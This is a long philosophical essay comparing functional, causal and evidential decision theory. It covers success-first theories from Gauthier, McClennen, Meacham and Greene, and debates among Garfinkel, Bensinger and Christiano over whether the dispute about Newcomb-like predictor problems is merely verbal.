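Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her theory. Meacham rejects this excuse and compares it to defending CDT in Death in Damascus by giving the agent a coin that Death can't predict, which changes the problem instead of solving it. The excuse would also help EDT more than CDT. A follower of EDT who can bind herself will do so before she looks into the transparent boxes, and will get her million, but a follower of CDT with the same ability still loses if the predictor made the forecast before she was born.

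MacAskill suggested that every theory does best by its own standard. In his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski replies that the theories are not on a par. He argues that if agents could choose a procedure for later problems, those who follow CDT or EDT would choose FDT over their own theory in many of the cases in the FDT paper, while those who follow FDT would choose to keep it.

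For CDT, this holds only while the agent can still influence the forecast. On Thursday, a CDT agent would rather become an FDT agent, but on Saturday she would rather stay as she is. EDT supports Demski's point in more cases. An EDT agent who has not looked inside the box would choose to become a one-boxer even on Saturday, because doing so would be good news about what the box contains.

The comparison also covers only two procedures at a time. In the table of the two Newcomb's problems, FDT scores far above P_CDT on the causal measure, as Demski says, but son-of-CDT scores higher still. A causal decision theorist who is free to choose any procedure therefore has a reason to drop P_CDT, but also has a reason to prefer son-of-CDT to FDT.

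FDT is not the only procedure that would choose itself. An agent who adopted son-of-CDT on Thursday will judge any later change by what it would have been best to commit to on Thursday, and by that standard she should keep son-of-CDT. Meacham similarly finds that CDT recommends itself in his cases if its followers can bind themselves. Demski allows that FDT may not be the only stable theory, and claims only that CDT and EDT are clearly not stable. A rule that told people to keep following it no matter what would also choose itself, so choosing itself can't be enough to make a theory correct.

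Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT is itself stable "so far as we know," and only in fair problems. It may be unstable in other problems, such as Schelling's robber case, where an FDT agent would drink the drug that makes the robber give up.

### The maker and the twin

Someone choosing a procedure for others may need to choose differently than she would for herself. Garfinkel imagines someone building twin AI systems who wants both to do well. If they will play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, she should make them cooperate. She writes the code for both, so her choice causes both moves, and each twin gets 2 instead of 1. Under R_CDT, she should therefore build something like FDT into them.

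Now suppose that R_CDT is true and that the agent choosing is one of the twins. The other twin already exists, and nothing the agent does to itself will change what that twin does, so the agent should commit itself to defecting. Bensinger agreed that a CDT agent would do this if its twin had been copied from it in the past. But he pointed out that an agent who expects to be copied in the future is in the maker's position, because changing itself now changes both players.

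Soares and Fallenstein describe another case where someone can reprogram one twin after the copying and wants that twin to do well. They agree with CDT that she should make it defect. A defender of FDT can accept this because the other twin shares its program with its sibling and not with her, so she learns nothing about its move from her own decision. FDT and CDT disagree only when the twin makes the choice itself.

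The same goes for Retro Blackmail. Before the program exists, its author can affect what anyone who steals its code will find. According to CDT, she should write a program that would refuse the researcher, even though a program that followed CDT would never change itself into one that refuses. "The procedure that CDT recommends" is therefore ambiguous until one specifies who is choosing, for whom, and when.

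Garfinkel tentatively held that the rival criteria disagree much less about which agents to build than about which acts are rational. They agree on building agents that take one box and twins that cooperate. He suspected that they might still diverge in some cases, and they do when someone predicts what the builder will do. Suppose a woman wants to build a robot that will bring home as much money as possible. On Friday, a predictor forecasts which kind of robot she will build on Saturday, and puts a million dollars in the robot's box only if the forecast is a one-boxer. If she follows CDT, she will build a two-boxer, since the box is already full or empty. If she follows FDT, she will build a one-boxer.

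## The reply that acts should be judged by the theories that produce them

Anyone who asks which procedure R_CDT recommends assumes that acts and procedures should be judged separately. Many defenders of FDT reject this assumption. They say they have not confused the two, because they are claiming that the right act is the one the right decision procedure produces.

Garfinkel suggested that philosophers who talk about CDT mostly mean R_CDT, while people who work on AI safety mostly mean P_CDT. Bensinger disagreed, saying that researchers around MIRI care mainly about the criterion of rightness, and that this is partly why they speak of "functional" and not "algorithmic" decision theory. Many algorithms can compute the same function, just as a person and a calculator can reach the same sum by different steps. FDT specifies which choice an agent should make in each situation but leaves open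 the mental steps that lead to it. Bensinger added that an FDT agent can therefore cooperate with anyone whose choices match FDT's in the relevant dilemmas, whatever computations produce those choices.

This answers part of the charge. MacAskill says in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT is not a rival to CDT if it only tells people which procedure to run. On Bensinger's account it tells them which choices are right, so the theories are rivals. But FDT might still judge choices by their fit with a good procedure instead of by their own results. Garfinkel formulated such a criterion for updateless decision theory, FDT's close relative. By this criterion, an act is rational only if it would have been chosen by the procedure that would have produced the most expected value if the agent had followed it all her life. He thought academic decision theorists should care a lot about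 whether the criterion is true.

Demski admits that FDT's defenders, himself included, often use language that doesn't distinguish between acts, policies and procedures. They do this because they think the three should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy takes the best acts. He thinks that separating them carefully makes the argument from success clearer but does not block it.

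Whenever a predictor responds to how people decide, the right act under CDT differs from the act that the best way of deciding would produce. One way to remove this difference is to evaluate ways of deciding first and let them determine which acts are right. Several philosophers had built theories like this before FDT. Schwarz groups some of them with FDT as theories on which agents should choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) names the tradition and gives its fullest defense.

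### Rational dispositions and resolute choosers

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), in a passage Greene quotes, counts a disposition as rational if and only if someone who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as the choices she would make with any other disposition. Gauthier infers from this that the acts the disposition produces are rational too, and Parfit attacked that inference. As MacIntosh (1989) outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, once someone has become disposed to behave morally toward similar people, because that benefits her most, it is rational for her to act morally.

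In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (1988) explains that Gauthier's "constrained maximizer" benefits from her disposition through the opportunities it brings her, not through the choices she makes once she has them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, someone who always maximizes her own utility may cooperate in the early rounds, because the other player would respond to a defection by defecting. In the last round she defects, because she has nothing more to gain from cooperating. A constrained maximizer cooperates even then, if she expects the other player to be like her. She does worse in that round than if she had defected, but people let her into arrangements from which they would exclude a defector.

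Greene restates Gauthier's inference in terms of plans: if following a plan that includes a certain act maximizes expected utility at some time, then the agent should later perform that act. The principle doesn't specify which time counts, so in Newcomb's problem it can support either choice, depending on whether the plan is evaluated before or after the prediction.

McClennen looks to the agent's actual resolutions. A "resolute chooser" resolves to follow the plan she judges best, and later acts on that resolve. If she hears about the predictor on Thursday, before the forecast, she resolves to take one box and does so on Sunday. If she first hears about the predictor on Sunday, after the forecast, she has made no such resolution and takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. Greene considers this a serious gap, because people in Newcomb's problem usually learn of the forecast only when they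 face the boxes.

According to McClennen, a resolute chooser never acts against her preferences at the time. When she comes to act, she prefers carrying out the plan to abandoning it, although she would prefer the results of abandoning it if she considered them on their own. He thinks such context-dependent preferences can be useful and are therefore rational. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objected that a similar proposal gives up "decision-tree separability," the principle that what is rational at a given point in a decision tree depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. FDT also gives up this principle, because it takes into account the branches where the box is empty even when the agent sees a full box and can no longer reach them.

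Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* fixes what Fisher sees as important problems in Gauthier's formulation, then compares the result with CDT. Fisher finds that intuitions give no strong reason to prefer either theory, but recommends the dispositional theory because it better serves the purposes for which people actually use a notion of rationality. That makes the question partly empirical, but it may not have a single answer. People use the notion both to predict how well someone's life will go and to advise her about a choice she already faces, and a theory could be better for the first purpose and worse for the second.

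### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

Christopher Meacham's theory comes out of a dispute about when a decision theory's counterintuitive results can be excused. When Eve follows CDT and is expelled from Eden for what she eats, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame her inability to bind herself. Meacham generalizes this excuse into the Binding Principle, which says that counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

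He shows that causal decision theorists should hesitate to accept it, using a case from Arntzenius. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90 percent chance of winning each one. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

A CDT agent bets on the Yankees every time, because nothing the predictor tells her affects the games. She can expect nine wins and one loss, which leaves her $7 ahead. An EDT agent reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and can expect to end up $7 behind. CDT's followers can then ask EDT's followers why they aren't rich. But an EDT agent who could bind herself before hearing from the predictor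 would bind herself to bet on the Yankees, so under the Binding Principle her losses don't count against EDT. The principle doesn't excuse CDT's poorer results in Newcomb's problem when the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born.

In other cases the principle does protect CDT. Meacham imagines a man standing halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, while Death waits in whichever city he predicts the man will enter. The man has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Each step toward a city makes him more confident that Death is there, so if he follows CDT, he keeps turning back. He knows in advance that he will spend four hours wandering in the desert when he could have been resting. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and walk straight there.

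Meacham rejects both the principle and the original excuse because new options change the decision problem. He says omniscience would be useful too, but its usefulness doesn't excuse a theory's bad results for people who lack it. He accepts only that a theory can't be faulted for a bad result that *no* theory could avoid without binding. This doesn't help CDT, because he can describe a theory that does avoid such results.

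The theory evaluates comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The score of a strategy *CS* is

$$\text{CoEU}(CS) = \sum_i ic(w_i : CS)\; iu(w_i)$$

where the *w* are possible worlds, *ic* gives the agent's initial degrees of belief, and *iu* gives her initial utilities. The colon can stand for either the causal or the evidential kind of supposition. The agent should perform whatever act the best strategy assigns to the problem in front of her. Meacham first called this "committal" decision theory and later "cohesive" decision theory.

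In effect, the agent does what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never had the chance, foresight or willpower to bind herself. This closes the gap in McClennen's theory and is close to the prior-optimal policy that Demski defends in the Bomb case. Like that policy, a strategy can respond to what the agent learns. Her initial beliefs determine only which strategy is best.

### Decision theory as an experiment

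Greene starts from results rather than from plans or commitments. He thinks of a decision theorist as a pharmacologist, who wants to know which treatments work and infers general principles from the findings. Most decision theorists instead start with principles that seem obvious and derive advice about cases from them.

Greene takes Thomas Schelling's work on coordination as a model. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they name the same one. According to Greene, standard game theory tells them to pick at random, which wins half the time. Most people do much better by saying heads. Schelling concluded that the best rule the players can find is a rational rule, however one explains it. This supports Greene's method, but it doesn't count against CDT, because once a player expects her partner to say heads, saying heads has the best causal effects.

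An experiment changes one thing, the independent variable, and measures how another, the dependent variable, changes as a result. Greene's experiments are thought experiments, and he deduces their results from the description of a problem. The dependent variable is how well things go by the agent's own standards. The independent variable could be either her acts or the decision theory she uses.

He explains the difference with a version of Newcomb's problem from James Joyce. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you $1,000. He is very good at predicting your choices, and last Friday he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse the offer.

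If the independent variable is the act, the experimenter holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, including Friday's deposit, and compares accepting with refusing. Accepting leaves you $1,000 richer. It still does if the psychologist first tells you whether he made the deposit. Being told makes the problem like the one with transparent boxes.

Now suppose the independent variable is the decision theory. The experimenter gives people different theories and holds fixed only what the theories don't affect. The deposit is no longer fixed, because the psychologist predicts what each person's theory will lead her to do. People whose theory recommends refusing tend to get the million, and those whose theory recommends accepting tend to get only the thousand. The result is again the same if they learn about the deposit first.

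Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that people who disagree about Newcomb's problem may agree about which kind of expected utility matters and disagree instead about which independent variable to study. In his terms, Schwarz's measure of success, which compares people who face the same choice, is an experiment on acts. EDT corresponds to an unusual experiment that varies acts but lets the forecast vary with them, and so measures a correlation.

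| Independent variable | What the experiment measures | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Causal effects | Take both | Take both |
| Acts | Correlations | Take one | Take both |
| Decision theories | Causal effects | Take one | Take one |

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* quotes a writer called AdamBell, who had been asking which decision would give the best result at the time and came to believe he should have asked which decision theory would.

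The last row of the table matches FDT, and so does Greene's verdict on the smoking lesion. Abstaining doesn't prevent the lesion, and neither does a theory that recommends abstaining, so both only deprive the agent of a pleasure. Greene therefore recommends one-boxing and smoking without having to suppose, as FDT does, that a function has an output it could not have.

### What the agent doesn't know

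Most decision theorists hold that the rational choice for someone depends on what she believes, and it isn't obvious how to experiment on a set of beliefs. Greene regards this as the largest obstacle to his approach. He proposes to describe everything in the agent's outlook that bears on the decision, and then imagine a situation in which that outlook is accurate, so that the real chances match her degrees of belief. The experimenter works out the average results in this situation, which Greene calls an "experimental resolution" of the problem.

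He points out that decision theorists already do this. Nozick's original text says only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor. If her confidence is misplaced, we can't infer what one-boxers earn. People who say that one-boxers get rich are imagining a world in which the predictor is reliable.

Some problems may have no clear resolution. In Death in Damascus, an agent comparing acts keeps changing her estimate of their effects as she deliberates. Greene doesn't think this matters, since the fact that some choices have unknown probabilities is no reason to ignore probabilities when one knows them. Comparing theories is easier. Nearly everyone in the original story dies whatever theory they follow, so the story gives no reason to prefer one. If one city is more pleasant than the other, the best theory recommends spending one's last day there. If people can buy a coin that Death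 can't predict, half the buyers survive, so the best theory recommends buying it.

Greene also restricts which experiments count. The agents must have accurate beliefs and unlimited power to think. The rewards and punishments must not refer to the agent's decision theory itself, a condition he calls "theory-extensionality." If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, the deaths are no evidence of how well CDT works. A placebo would likewise outperform a good flu treatment if someone poisoned only the patients who got the treatment. That condition resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's restriction to fair problems.

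He suspects that no theory is the most effective in every admissible experiment, so by his criterion the rational act is the one recommended by a decision theory that works best in the case at hand. This criterion is openly indirect, since it judges acts by the theories that recommend them, so someone who holds it isn't confusing acts with procedures.

Greene finds that all the earlier theories, including Meacham's, fall short of this standard. He requires any success-first theory to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Meacham's theory recommends smoking only if the colon in its formula stands for causal supposition. On that reading, however, its advice about the boxes depends on the answer to a strange question. Suppose the predictor makes her forecast at noon on July 1, 2017. Adopting a strategy of one-boxing before then has good effects,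 but adopting it afterwards costs the agent $1,000. To find the best strategy, she must ask how likely she would think it, if she had no evidence at all, that noon on July 1, 2017 was still in the future.

Greene doubts that this probability has a definite value. Even if it has, the theory's advice will be unstable. If *p* is the probability that the forecast is still to come and the predictor is nearly perfect, one-boxing gains $999,000 with probability *p* and loses $1,000 otherwise. It is better only if

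$$999{,}000\,p > 1{,}000\,(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > 0.001.$$

So the theory could recommend taking both boxes merely because the predictor made her forecast early in history, even though people who follow a one-boxing theory would still get rich.

Greene says in passing that FDT might solve this problem, because its recommendations depend on what the agent's decision function outputs and not on when the forecast took place. He thinks further experiments are needed to tell whether FDT works as claimed. In *Rationality and Success* (2013), he had proposed "inceptive maximization," on which an agent follows the plan that would have maximized expected value at the beginning.

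### Why theories and not acts?

A causal decision theorist can accept both of Greene's main experiments and say that only the one on acts bears on which act is rational. To answer her, Greene has to show that decision theories are the right independent variable. His main reason for thinking they are is that it would be odd if being rational held people back. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, and one tends to do better, she would seem to be the more rational.

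Greene also rejects the usual explanation of why two-boxers are poor. Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxing when she foresees it, whether or not one-boxing is irrational. He thinks that people who care about the effects of acts should simply accept that rational agents end up worse off.

But many of them do accept it. Greene himself grants that someone who cares only about acts has no puzzle. He then writes that the "ultimate justification" for rejecting theories that lead to disaster is that decision theories are the proper independent variable, which is the claim he needed to support. The remark about oddness is a reason, but one that Lewis and his followers have always resisted.

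Parfit had already questioned how much the oddness shows. Gauthier thought his view had the advantage of keeping practical rationality from being a curse, although he conceded that rationality in forming beliefs could still be one. Parfit replied that Gauthier could avoid this too, by calling any reasoning rational if it is in the reasoner's interests. Nobody should make that change, because crazy reasoning doesn't become rational when it benefits the reasoner. So we already accept that rationality in forming beliefs can be a hindrance. Greene could answer that someone who rewards crazy reasoning is rewarding a way of thinking, which his restrictions exclude, while Newcomb's predictor rewards a choice. That answer is fair, but it shows only that the two cases differ, not that rationality in action can never be a hindrance when the rewards depend on choices.

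Greene's account of people with limited time and brainpower suggests another reason for this reply. An act has the same results however someone selects it, so the best act for a slow thinker is also the best act for an ideal one. We can therefore learn about slow thinkers only by comparing the methods they might use. Greene suggests that studying methods for ideal agents as well would give decision theory a single subject. A single subject would be convenient, but a causal decision theorist already has a place for such research. She will say that it concerns decision procedures, and that Greene's own account explains why the standard for acts doesn't depend on them.

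*Rationality and Success* offers a broader defense. Greene compares his view to reliabilism, which judges ways of forming beliefs by how reliably they lead to truth. He judges ways of deciding by how reliably they lead to what is valuable, given accurate beliefs. He grants that the two sides may seem to be at an impasse without some further consideration, and he looks for one in the methods of science. He holds that rationality helps explain and predict what happens. On his account, rational people tend to do better, and given enough time and varied enough surroundings, people will come to adopt the norms that bring success.

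A causal decision theorist can also predict that one-boxers will get rich and that their habits will spread, and she explains this by how predictors treat them. Greene's concept adds only the description of this process as progress toward greater rationality. That description gives people who find it natural a reason to study theories, but it may not give one to someone who wants to know what to do about the boxes in front of her.

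Greene's choice of variable also matters less than it seems to, and less than the timing of the experiment. Suppose a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time fills the opaque boxes on Friday, and on Sunday an experimenter randomly assigns people to take one box or both. She can do this by giving them either a decision theory or a pill that controls only this choice.

| The experimenter assigns | On Thursday | On Saturday |
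|---|---|---|
| A decision theory | One-boxers average $979,000 more | Two-boxers average $1,000 more |
| A single choice | One-boxers average $979,000 more | Two-boxers average $1,000 more |

The rows are identical because the boxes are already full or empty on Saturday, and assigning theories at random then gives both groups the same share of full boxes. The predictor will be wrong about many of these people, but that happens in any experiment that holds the forecast fixed, including Greene's own experiment on acts.

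Greene says an experiment on theories should begin when the agent can adopt one, so that it captures all of a theory's effects. That is sensible if the aim is to find out everything a theory does over a lifetime. But someone who reconsiders her theory on Saturday can adopt one then too, and doing so has no effect on Friday's forecast. Greene needs a reason why this person should be guided by the results of an experiment that began on Thursday. The disagreement is then about which moment to evaluate from, which FDT's defenders and critics already disagreed about.

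Greene also departs from FDT on forecasts made before the agent was born. He says that an experiment which counts them is studying whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality. FDT recommends one-boxing even in those cases, so its defenders can't rely on Greene's argument there. They may not be able to rely on it in Bomb either, because MacAskill says only that the predictor is long dead. If she died before the agent was born, Greene's experiment doesn't support taking Left.

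### Why follow the rule now?

Any theory that judges acts by their fit with something else also invites the charge of "rule worship" that critics make against rule-consequentialism. Rule-consequentialists recommend rules because they do good, so it seems perverse to obey the rules when disobeying would do more good.

Parfit makes this point against Gauthier, who had defended a person who threatens to retaliate, fails to deter the attack, and then carries out the threat with disastrous results. Gauthier argues that she has a reason to carry it out because the expected utility of her policy depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit grants that the policy's expected utility may have depended on this and asks, "But why should she remain faithful now?" The same question applies to an agent who sees the million and is about to leave the thousand behind.

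Defenders of FDT can answer part of the objection better than rule-consequentialists can. If breaking a promise would sometimes do more good, a rule that allows for those cases looks better than one that doesn't, and with enough exceptions rule-consequentialism turns into act-consequentialism. With a predictor, adding an exception changes what the rule brings about. In Drescher's version of the transparent problem, an agent who plans to take one box if she sees the million, and both boxes otherwise, averages $990,010. If she adds an exception for when she can see the million, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and her average falls to $11,000. So the exception would not improve her plan. But this doesn't explain why she should follow a plan at all once the money is in front of her.

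Meacham considers a similar question, why anyone should do what seems best by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He answers that if "best" means best by the standard theory, the question assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means best by his own theory, someone who follows that theory is already doing what is best given her current beliefs. If the question is why anyone should accept his theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively right advice in several cases where the standard theory doesn't.

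This position is consistent, and rule-consequentialists can take a similar one if they defend their view by its fit with people's moral convictions rather than by an overriding aim of doing the most good. But FDT's defenders can then no longer say that utility comes first and that intuitions about strange cases deserve little trust. If intuitive verdicts can support the theory, the intuitive verdict in Bomb counts against it. Meacham admits that his own theory gives some bad advice. In one case, an alcoholic enjoys her local bar but believes that she will probably start drinking if she goes there. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going.

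Other replies give the agent a new reason to keep to the plan. McClennen's resolute chooser comes to prefer carrying it out. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* appeals to something like cooperation with one's past self, which it treats as a consideration from outside decision theory. Either reason might move a real person. But if the agent cares about keeping to her plan, R_CDT can include that among the things she wants, and it may recommend the same act. If she cares only about money, these replies give her no reason to keep to the plan. Some defenders of FDT add that a deterministic agent is just the procedure it runs, so there is no separate chooser who could depart from the rule.

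The best answer is for FDT's defenders to give up the indirect criterion altogether. Someone can be guilty of rule worship only if breaking the rule would be better by the standard that justifies it. R_FDT ranks the outputs of an agent's decision function by their own results, everywhere that function is computed or predicted. By that standard, one-boxing has the best results of any output available to the agent. She one-boxes because she thinks the act itself is best, so she isn't following a rule that it would be better to break. FDT's defenders then don't need the premise that an act is right when a good procedure produces it.

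How persuasive this is depends on whether she can see the million. With an opaque box, she can't, and when she supposes that she takes both boxes, she also supposes that the million probably isn't there. So if she accepts FDT's way of supposing, she has no reason to believe that breaking the rule would make her richer. With transparent boxes, she can see the million. She has to credit her choice with money she can already take, because it probably wouldn't be there if her function had a different output for this situation. The hitchhiker who pays her driver reasons the same way about her life, which has already been saved.

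In Bomb, an agent who follows FDT can't point to any benefit she has received. Taking Left has good results only in possibilities she knows did not come about, and FDT weighs these by their probability before she saw the bomb. She can reply that she isn't worshipping a rule, because Left is best by her standard. But a critic can still ask why she should burn for the sake of those possibilities.

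## Whether the dispute is only about words

FDT's defenders and critics agree about most of what happens in these cases. Schwarz grants that nearly everyone who leaves the $1,000 gets $1 million, but he still calls the choice irrational. Both sides also think an agent should make herself a one-boxer if she can do so before the prediction. Perhaps, then, they differ only in how they use the word "rational".

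Paul Christiano, a machine learning researcher, took roughly this view in an outtake from his interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. *Christiano decision theory excerpt* transcribes the outtake. Wiblin and Harris (2019) published the main interview as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*.

Christiano separates the dispute over "updatelessness" from the dispute between causal and evidential theories, about which he thinks everyone is fairly uncertain. An updateless agent chooses as she would have planned to choose before she observed anything, which is why she leaves the thousand behind even when she can see the million. Christiano thinks the disagreement about updatelessness is largely semantic. People who build AI systems want to know how a machine should make decisions, and he thinks hardly anyone would have it use CDT once the question was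 precise. Even causal decision theorists would advise against it, because building such a machine has bad consequences. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about which questions are interesting and what words like "right" mean. He finds that less alarming than a disagreement about facts, since communities that seldom talk to each other can get by with different usage. Schmied's commitment theory starts from a similar idea.

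Christiano adds that most causal decision theorists would, if they could, stop doing what they call right and become the kind of person it is good to be. But they would want this only while the change could still affect a forecast. Suppose a woman who has never thought about predictors is looking at two full boxes and asks two friends for advice. The causal decision theorist tells her to take the thousand, and the defender of FDT tells her to leave it. Even if the friends stopped using the word "rational", they would still give her opposite advice.

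Christiano mentions a possible disagreement about facts. If he were at the cash machine in the hitchhiker case, he would be open to the idea that he existed only in the mind of the driver deciding whether to rescue him. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously has a causal reason to pay.

### Whether there is a fact to disagree about

In his exchange with Bensinger, Garfinkel denied that the distinction between criteria and procedures is purely semantic. His essay *Realism and Rationality* (2019) explains what he thinks is at stake. He uses "realism" to mean roughly the view that there are some things people should do or think, and "anti-realism" to mean the view that there are none. If anti-realism is true, no decision theory is correct. Garfinkel is puzzled that many people in the rationalist community call themselves anti-realists and also argue that FDT is correct. He compares them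 to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one.

Many philosophers who argue about what is rational deny that their claims can be restated in terms of preferences or winnings. Garfinkel illustrates why with a case based on an argument of Parfit's. The devil offers a dying man a year of certain torture in exchange for a one in a trillion chance of winning both a trillion years of equally intense pleasure and a lollipop. The man cares only about pleasure and pain. In expected value, the chance of the trillion years exactly offsets the torture, so the lollipop makes the deal slightly positive. One theorist says he should accept for that reason. Another says he should refuse, because he will almost certainly be tortured for nothing. If "should" simply meant "would maximize expected value," the first theorist would be stating a tautology and the second an obvious falsehood,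 but they seem to disagree about something more.

One can argue the same way about Newcomb's problem. If "rational" meant "having the best causal effects," CDT would be true by definition, and a different definition would make FDT true instead, but neither side thinks such a definition settles the dispute.

This shows that the two sides mean to disagree about a further fact, but not that there is one. Garfinkel stops short of calling himself a realist, because he thinks nobody has answered the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that natural selection did not favor people for having accurate normative intuitions, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those intuitions matched the normative facts. This is awkward for him because his case for R_CDT rests on how plausible he finds Don't Make Things Worse. If Street is right, there could be a fact about whether to leave the thousand behind,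 but neither his intuition nor the intuition that rational people should do best would be a guide to it.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, a blog post that Garfinkel cites, denies that there is any well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. Garfinkel has a similar worry about ranking algorithms by performance. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. If one of two cooperators had been born with an algorithm that defects, she would have got 3 instead of 2. If both had been born with it, each would have got only 1. He doubts that we can do much more than list such comparisons and note which algorithm does better in each.

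### What the correctness of a principle would consist in

Bensinger asked Garfinkel what could make a principle like Don't Make Things Worse correct. He said human brains did not evolve a detector for the normative. In other disputes, he can explain how people tell who is right. If two alien species disagree about whether carbon atoms have six protons, they can examine some carbon. If they disagree about what is provable in arithmetic, they can write out a proof that anyone can check. If they disagree about whether suffering is valuable in itself, they can at least find out what each species values.

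He was willing to accept "I don't know yet" as an answer about Don't Make Things Worse. He would also have accepted that people simply care about not making things worse, though he doubted that the "warm glow of feeling causally efficacious" could outweigh everything they give up for it. But he thought it was false that the principle helps people get the other things they want.

Bensinger saw three options for decision theory as a whole. It might not be normative at all. It might be normative in the way "murder is bad" is, which on his account expresses something humans happen to value. Or it might be normative in the way probability theory and medical advice are, for anyone who wants accurate beliefs or good health. He rejected the comparison with murder, because decision theory is about how to pursue whatever one values. He thought one side of the disagreement about CDT and FDT is making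 a mistake, and that the two sides are not just expressing different values.

Garfinkel replied that he meant something else, an irreducible claim about what a person should do. He quoted Parfit, who explained a reason as something that "counts in favour of" an act or attitude and thought no more helpful definition was possible. Bensinger answered with the example of a robot that revises its hypotheses in light of what it observes and picks actions that serve its goals. The robot needs a word for how far an observation supports a hypothesis, or how far a probability supports an action. Bensinger thinks this captures a good deal of what people mean by "a reason," with nothing mysterious left over. Garfinkel responded that when philosophers insist they don't mean anything like this, others should believe them, even if their question turns out to be confused.

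The comparison with medicine suits FDT's defenders best, since everyone in this debate wants the agent to get utility. But doctors who disagree about a drug can find out what it does. Garfinkel points out that decision theorists already agree about what each choice would cause and how much money each kind of agent tends to earn. They must decide whether to hold the forecast fixed before they can say which of these facts shows what is useful. So Bensinger's question is as hard to answer for FDT as for CDT.

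Bensinger did try to identify the mistake. He thinks CDT appeals to people because they imagine themselves outside the causes of their own behavior. Suppose someone resolves to take only one box, finds it empty because the predictor made a rare error, and takes the thousand after all. She feels she is getting away with something, but Bensinger thinks she was wrong about herself and had been following a less profitable rule from the start.

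Garfinkel worried that this argument would undermine every claim about what people should do, because a deterministic two-boxer could not have taken one box any more than a deterministic one-boxer could have taken both. Bensinger had no objection to calling a determined act a choice, but he complained that CDT's argument for two-boxing appeals to a payoff of $1,001,000 that nobody can get when the predictor is infallible. Garfinkel answered that taking only an empty box can be just as impossible, yet theories like FDT recommend it in some versions of the problem. Another participant, who defended FDT, accepted that agents should sometimes act for the sake of outcomes their own observations rule out. If so, reasoning from impossible outcomes can't by itself be CDT's mistake.

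### The comparison with voting rules

ESRogs, a commenter on *Realism and Rationality*, suggested that there may be no single correct criterion. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates satisfies a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Some voting systems may still be better than others, but people may have to stop looking for the one correct system. In the exchange between Garfinkel and Bensinger, ESRogs applied this reasoning to Don't Make Things Worse and No Self-Effacement, the principle that a correct criterion never recommends adopting a procedure it condemns. ESRogs asked whether there is anything left to argue about once everyone agrees that CDT satisfies Don't Make Things Worse and that updateless theories make better policies.

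Garfinkel answered that people often discover that two properties they ascribed to something are incompatible, and that they usually give up one of the properties but still believe the thing exists. For example, someone might think a politician is incompetent and also that he is successfully carrying out an evil long-term plan. When she notices the conflict, she will probably decide that he is competent after all. Garfinkel likewise still believes there is a correct criterion, and drops No Self-Effacement.

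ESRogs replied that nobody doubted that the politician existed, whereas people do dispute whether there is a single correct criterion. Normativity might be fifteen overlapping things that usually go together. ESRogs had made a similar point about "north." For most purposes, it is both where a compass points and the direction of the Earth's axis, but in Greenland the two differ.

The compass example is helpful because a traveler in Greenland can choose between the two meanings by asking which one will get her home. An agent who wants money and sees two full boxes can likewise ask which meaning of "rational" will get her more of it, but the answer depends on what she means by "more". CDT's meaning will get her more from now on, and FDT's will get her more on average over the ways things could have gone. So she can accept that "rational" is ambiguous and still not know what to do.

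### Misunderstandings about predictors

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) argues that someone is a one-boxer if and only if they one-box, and that critics who think it can be good to be a one-boxer but wrong to one-box have therefore misunderstood the problem.

In the essay's story, Omega tosses a fair coin and puts a sleeping woman in one of two identical-looking rooms. When she wakes, she can take or leave a box, which holds $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, the same as the gamble in counterfactual mugging, on which the story is modeled. Advice about what to do if the coin landed tails would be useless to her, because she can't tell whether it did. The essay claims that critics make the same mistake about the Bomb case when they say that the agent knows she will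 burn. She might be the predictor's simulation, in which case taking Left harms nobody.

Like Armstrong's argument about Bomb, this reply doesn't apply if the predictor analyzes the agent's brain without simulating her, as one commenter pointed out. The claim about one-boxers also fails to answer the critics, because they can accept that the disposition and the act always come together and still judge them differently. Similarly, a patient who can't take a drug without feeling sick may be glad to take it and still think the sickness is bad.

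*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (July 2026) traces the dispute to an old question in game theory, whether to honor a commitment when doing so is no longer beneficial. That makes it a disagreement about what to do, even if the meaning of "rational" can't settle it. The post also claims that CDT agents can't believe in reliable predictors of themselves. This is overstated. A CDT agent can believe that a predictor is nearly always right about her, but she holds the forecast fixed when she compares her options.

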